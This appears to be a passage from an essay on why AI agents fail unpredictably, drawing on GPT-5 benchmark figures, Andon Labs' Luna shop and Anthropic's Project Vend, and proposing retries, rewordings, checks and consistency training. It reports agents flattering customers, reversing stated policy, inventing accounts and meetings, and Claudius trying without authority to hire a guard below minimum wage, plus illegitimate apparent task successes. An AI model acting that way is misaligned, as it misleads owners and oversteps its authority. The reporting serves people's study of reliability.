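A model with an even chance of succeeding at every task would have the same average success rate, but its pass^8 would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks GPT-5 can do, and a user can reduce it by keeping a record of what has worked. Giving the model shorter tasks also helps on average, but there are some short tasks that it always fails.

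Some recorded successes would also disappoint a user. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Checking only whether the final test passes could miss these.

### Why people misjudge where a model will succeed

We judge what other people can do by generalising from what we have seen them do. If a travel agent has planned a trip through four countries, we assume he can copy a date correctly. This usually works because most people find the same things easy or hard. But a model can do something most people find difficult and then fail at something they would not think to check.

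In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, put Luna, an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of a San Francisco shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, planned the interior and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone to work on the opening day. It also had trouble reproducing its own logo, a simple smiley face. An owner who had watched Luna recruit staff would have had little reason to check the rota, while someone who had seen only the logos might have refused to let it recruit anyone.

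The length of a task is also only a rough guide to whether a system will complete it, since GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others that took people about as long. It isn't obvious which conditions will cause trouble, either. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that rewording instructions impaired agents' performance more than broken tools did, since a person would usually find a broken tool much more disruptive.

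Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But knowing that an assistant makes mistakes doesn't help a user decide which of today's ten bookings to check, and the assistant's stated confidence is not yet a dependable guide.

Users also tend to infer too much from a short record of success. An assistant that gets 14% of bookings wrong would still get twenty in a row right about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Any prediction from such a run also assumes that the next booking is similar to the first twenty.

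### A shop that Claude ran

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, shows how these problems combine in a job that lasts for weeks. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius was told to make a profit, and could search for suppliers, set prices, message customers and ask Andon Labs staff to restock. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

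Claudius found specialist suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. Because the shop ran only once, we can't compare how Claudius would make the same decision across several runs, but we can see which mistakes recurred and which were temporary.

Claudius repeatedly set bad prices. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. Buying cubes to resell at a loss caused the largest fall in the shop's value. Claudius only once raised a price in response to high demand. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.

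Claudius's discounts look more erratic. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The reversal makes little sense if Claudius was pursuing profit, but it fits a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. An owner who expected Claudius to pursue profit would have believed the announcement, while one who expected it to please the latest customer could have predicted that the discounts would return.

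Other failures were harder to anticipate. For a time, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blazer and tie. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. The character view can explain why the mistakes had a human form, but the owner could not have used it to predict when they would happen.

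One missed sale doesn't fit either group. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Without a second offer like it, we can't tell whether Claudius would always miss such an opportunity.

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up from December of that year, describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Claudius now used Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Prices went up and customers had to wait longer, but the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic considers the compulsory procedures among the most effective changes. But it made many changes at once, and employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so we can't say how much each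 of these contributed.

A supervisor helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. Seymour approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Another agent, which only designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful.

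Some of the remaining errors also look steady. Both Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried, without authority, to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

At Luna's shop, which opened in April 2026, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna did give informal warnings and arrange extra training over several months, but recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs told it to look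 for its own rules. They then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Luna was steadily lenient here, but its conduct was inconsistent with its written policy. It could make a better decision once the policy was back in its context, as with the commitments that Perrier and Bennett describe.

By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. That isn't strong evidence against Luna as a manager, since the rent was $7,500 a month and, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders set up the shop to find out what agents can't yet do.

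### Matching the remedy to the variation

Repeating a request helps when errors are random, but results on OSWorld show that they often are not. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 99.4% of tasks (1 − 0.424⁶). With up to five retries after it learned that it had failed, it succeeded only 64.5% of the time. Most tasks that failed at first therefore still failed after the retries, although some failed attempts may have made the next one harder. Retrying also multiplies the cost of running the model, and it requires some way to recognise a failure and undo it.

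A user can test whether an answer depends on the wording of her request by comparing rewordings with exact repeats. Rare effects take many attempts to find. If one wording in ten changes the booking, there is a 59% chance that five random rewordings will all miss the problem, and she would need 29 for a 95% chance of finding it. She needs fewer attempts if she picks rewordings that are likely to expose a bias, for instance by asking both "Should I take the 06.33?" and "Should I avoid the 06.33?" If the assistant answers "no" to both, she knows that she can't rely on either answer, but she still doesn't know which train to take.

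Narrower instructions reduce ambiguity. If a traveller says "Book me a cheap train to Leeds on Friday", the assistant has to decide how cheap and how early the train should be, and how many changes are acceptable. She could instead ask for the cheapest direct train that arrives before ten on 9 October and costs less than £60, and tell the assistant to ask her if there isn't one. She then has fewer possible results to anticipate. But she has to think of the relevant conditions herself, and a rule that excludes bad options may also exclude a good one, such as a much cheaper train with one easy change.

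Narrow instructions also won't help if the assistant loses track of them. Reminders, written records and compulsory procedures work better for long jobs because they put the relevant information back into the context just before the model needs it. Luna's attendance policy would have been more useful if software had shown it to Luna whenever an employee arrived late.

A check before an irreversible step can catch random errors, steady errors and lost instructions. In the second phase, Claudius could not itself pay for stock, so a person saw every purchase first. Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff, so their pay and legal protection do not depend on Luna's judgement alone. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without such a check. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable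 when it works unattended.

We can estimate when a check is worth making. If q is the chance of an error, d the share of errors that the check catches, L the loss from an error and c the cost of checking, it pays when

q × d × L > c

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of bookings wrong, a wrong ticket costs the traveller £80, and she catches nine errors in ten by reading the details before payment. Each check then saves her 0.05 × 0.9 × £80 = £3.60 on average, which is probably worth a minute of her time. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, each check saves only 36p. But if a wrong purchase could cost her £5,000, a check would save £22.50 even at the lower rate.

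The calculation depends on d staying high, and people who have approved a hundred correct bookings may stop reading them carefully. Directing their attention to the most likely mistakes helps. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues studied, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, so the amount is worth checking separately. A second model can do some of the checking more cheaply, but Seymour's approvals show why it should not be another copy of the first.

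Users have to apply these remedies themselves for each job, but developers can try to remove the variation from the model itself through consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when only an irrelevant feature changes. To reduce flattery, for example, a developer could ask the model which of two trains is cheaper and record its answer. The developer would then add "I'm sure it's the 07.03" to the question and train the model to give the same answer as before. Because the training target is the model's own earlier answer, nobody has to write out the correct answer to every question.

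This directly addresses variation across wordings, including cases where repeating a request would give the same biased answer each time. But the training covers only the kinds of change the developer thought of, so a model that has learned to ignore a user's opinion may still change its answer when a list is reordered. The developer also has to choose changes that are irrelevant. A model that learned to ignore everything a traveller adds to her request would ignore her mention of a heavy suitcase. And if the model's original answer was wrong because it misread the timetable, the training would teach it to recommend the wrong train however she asked.
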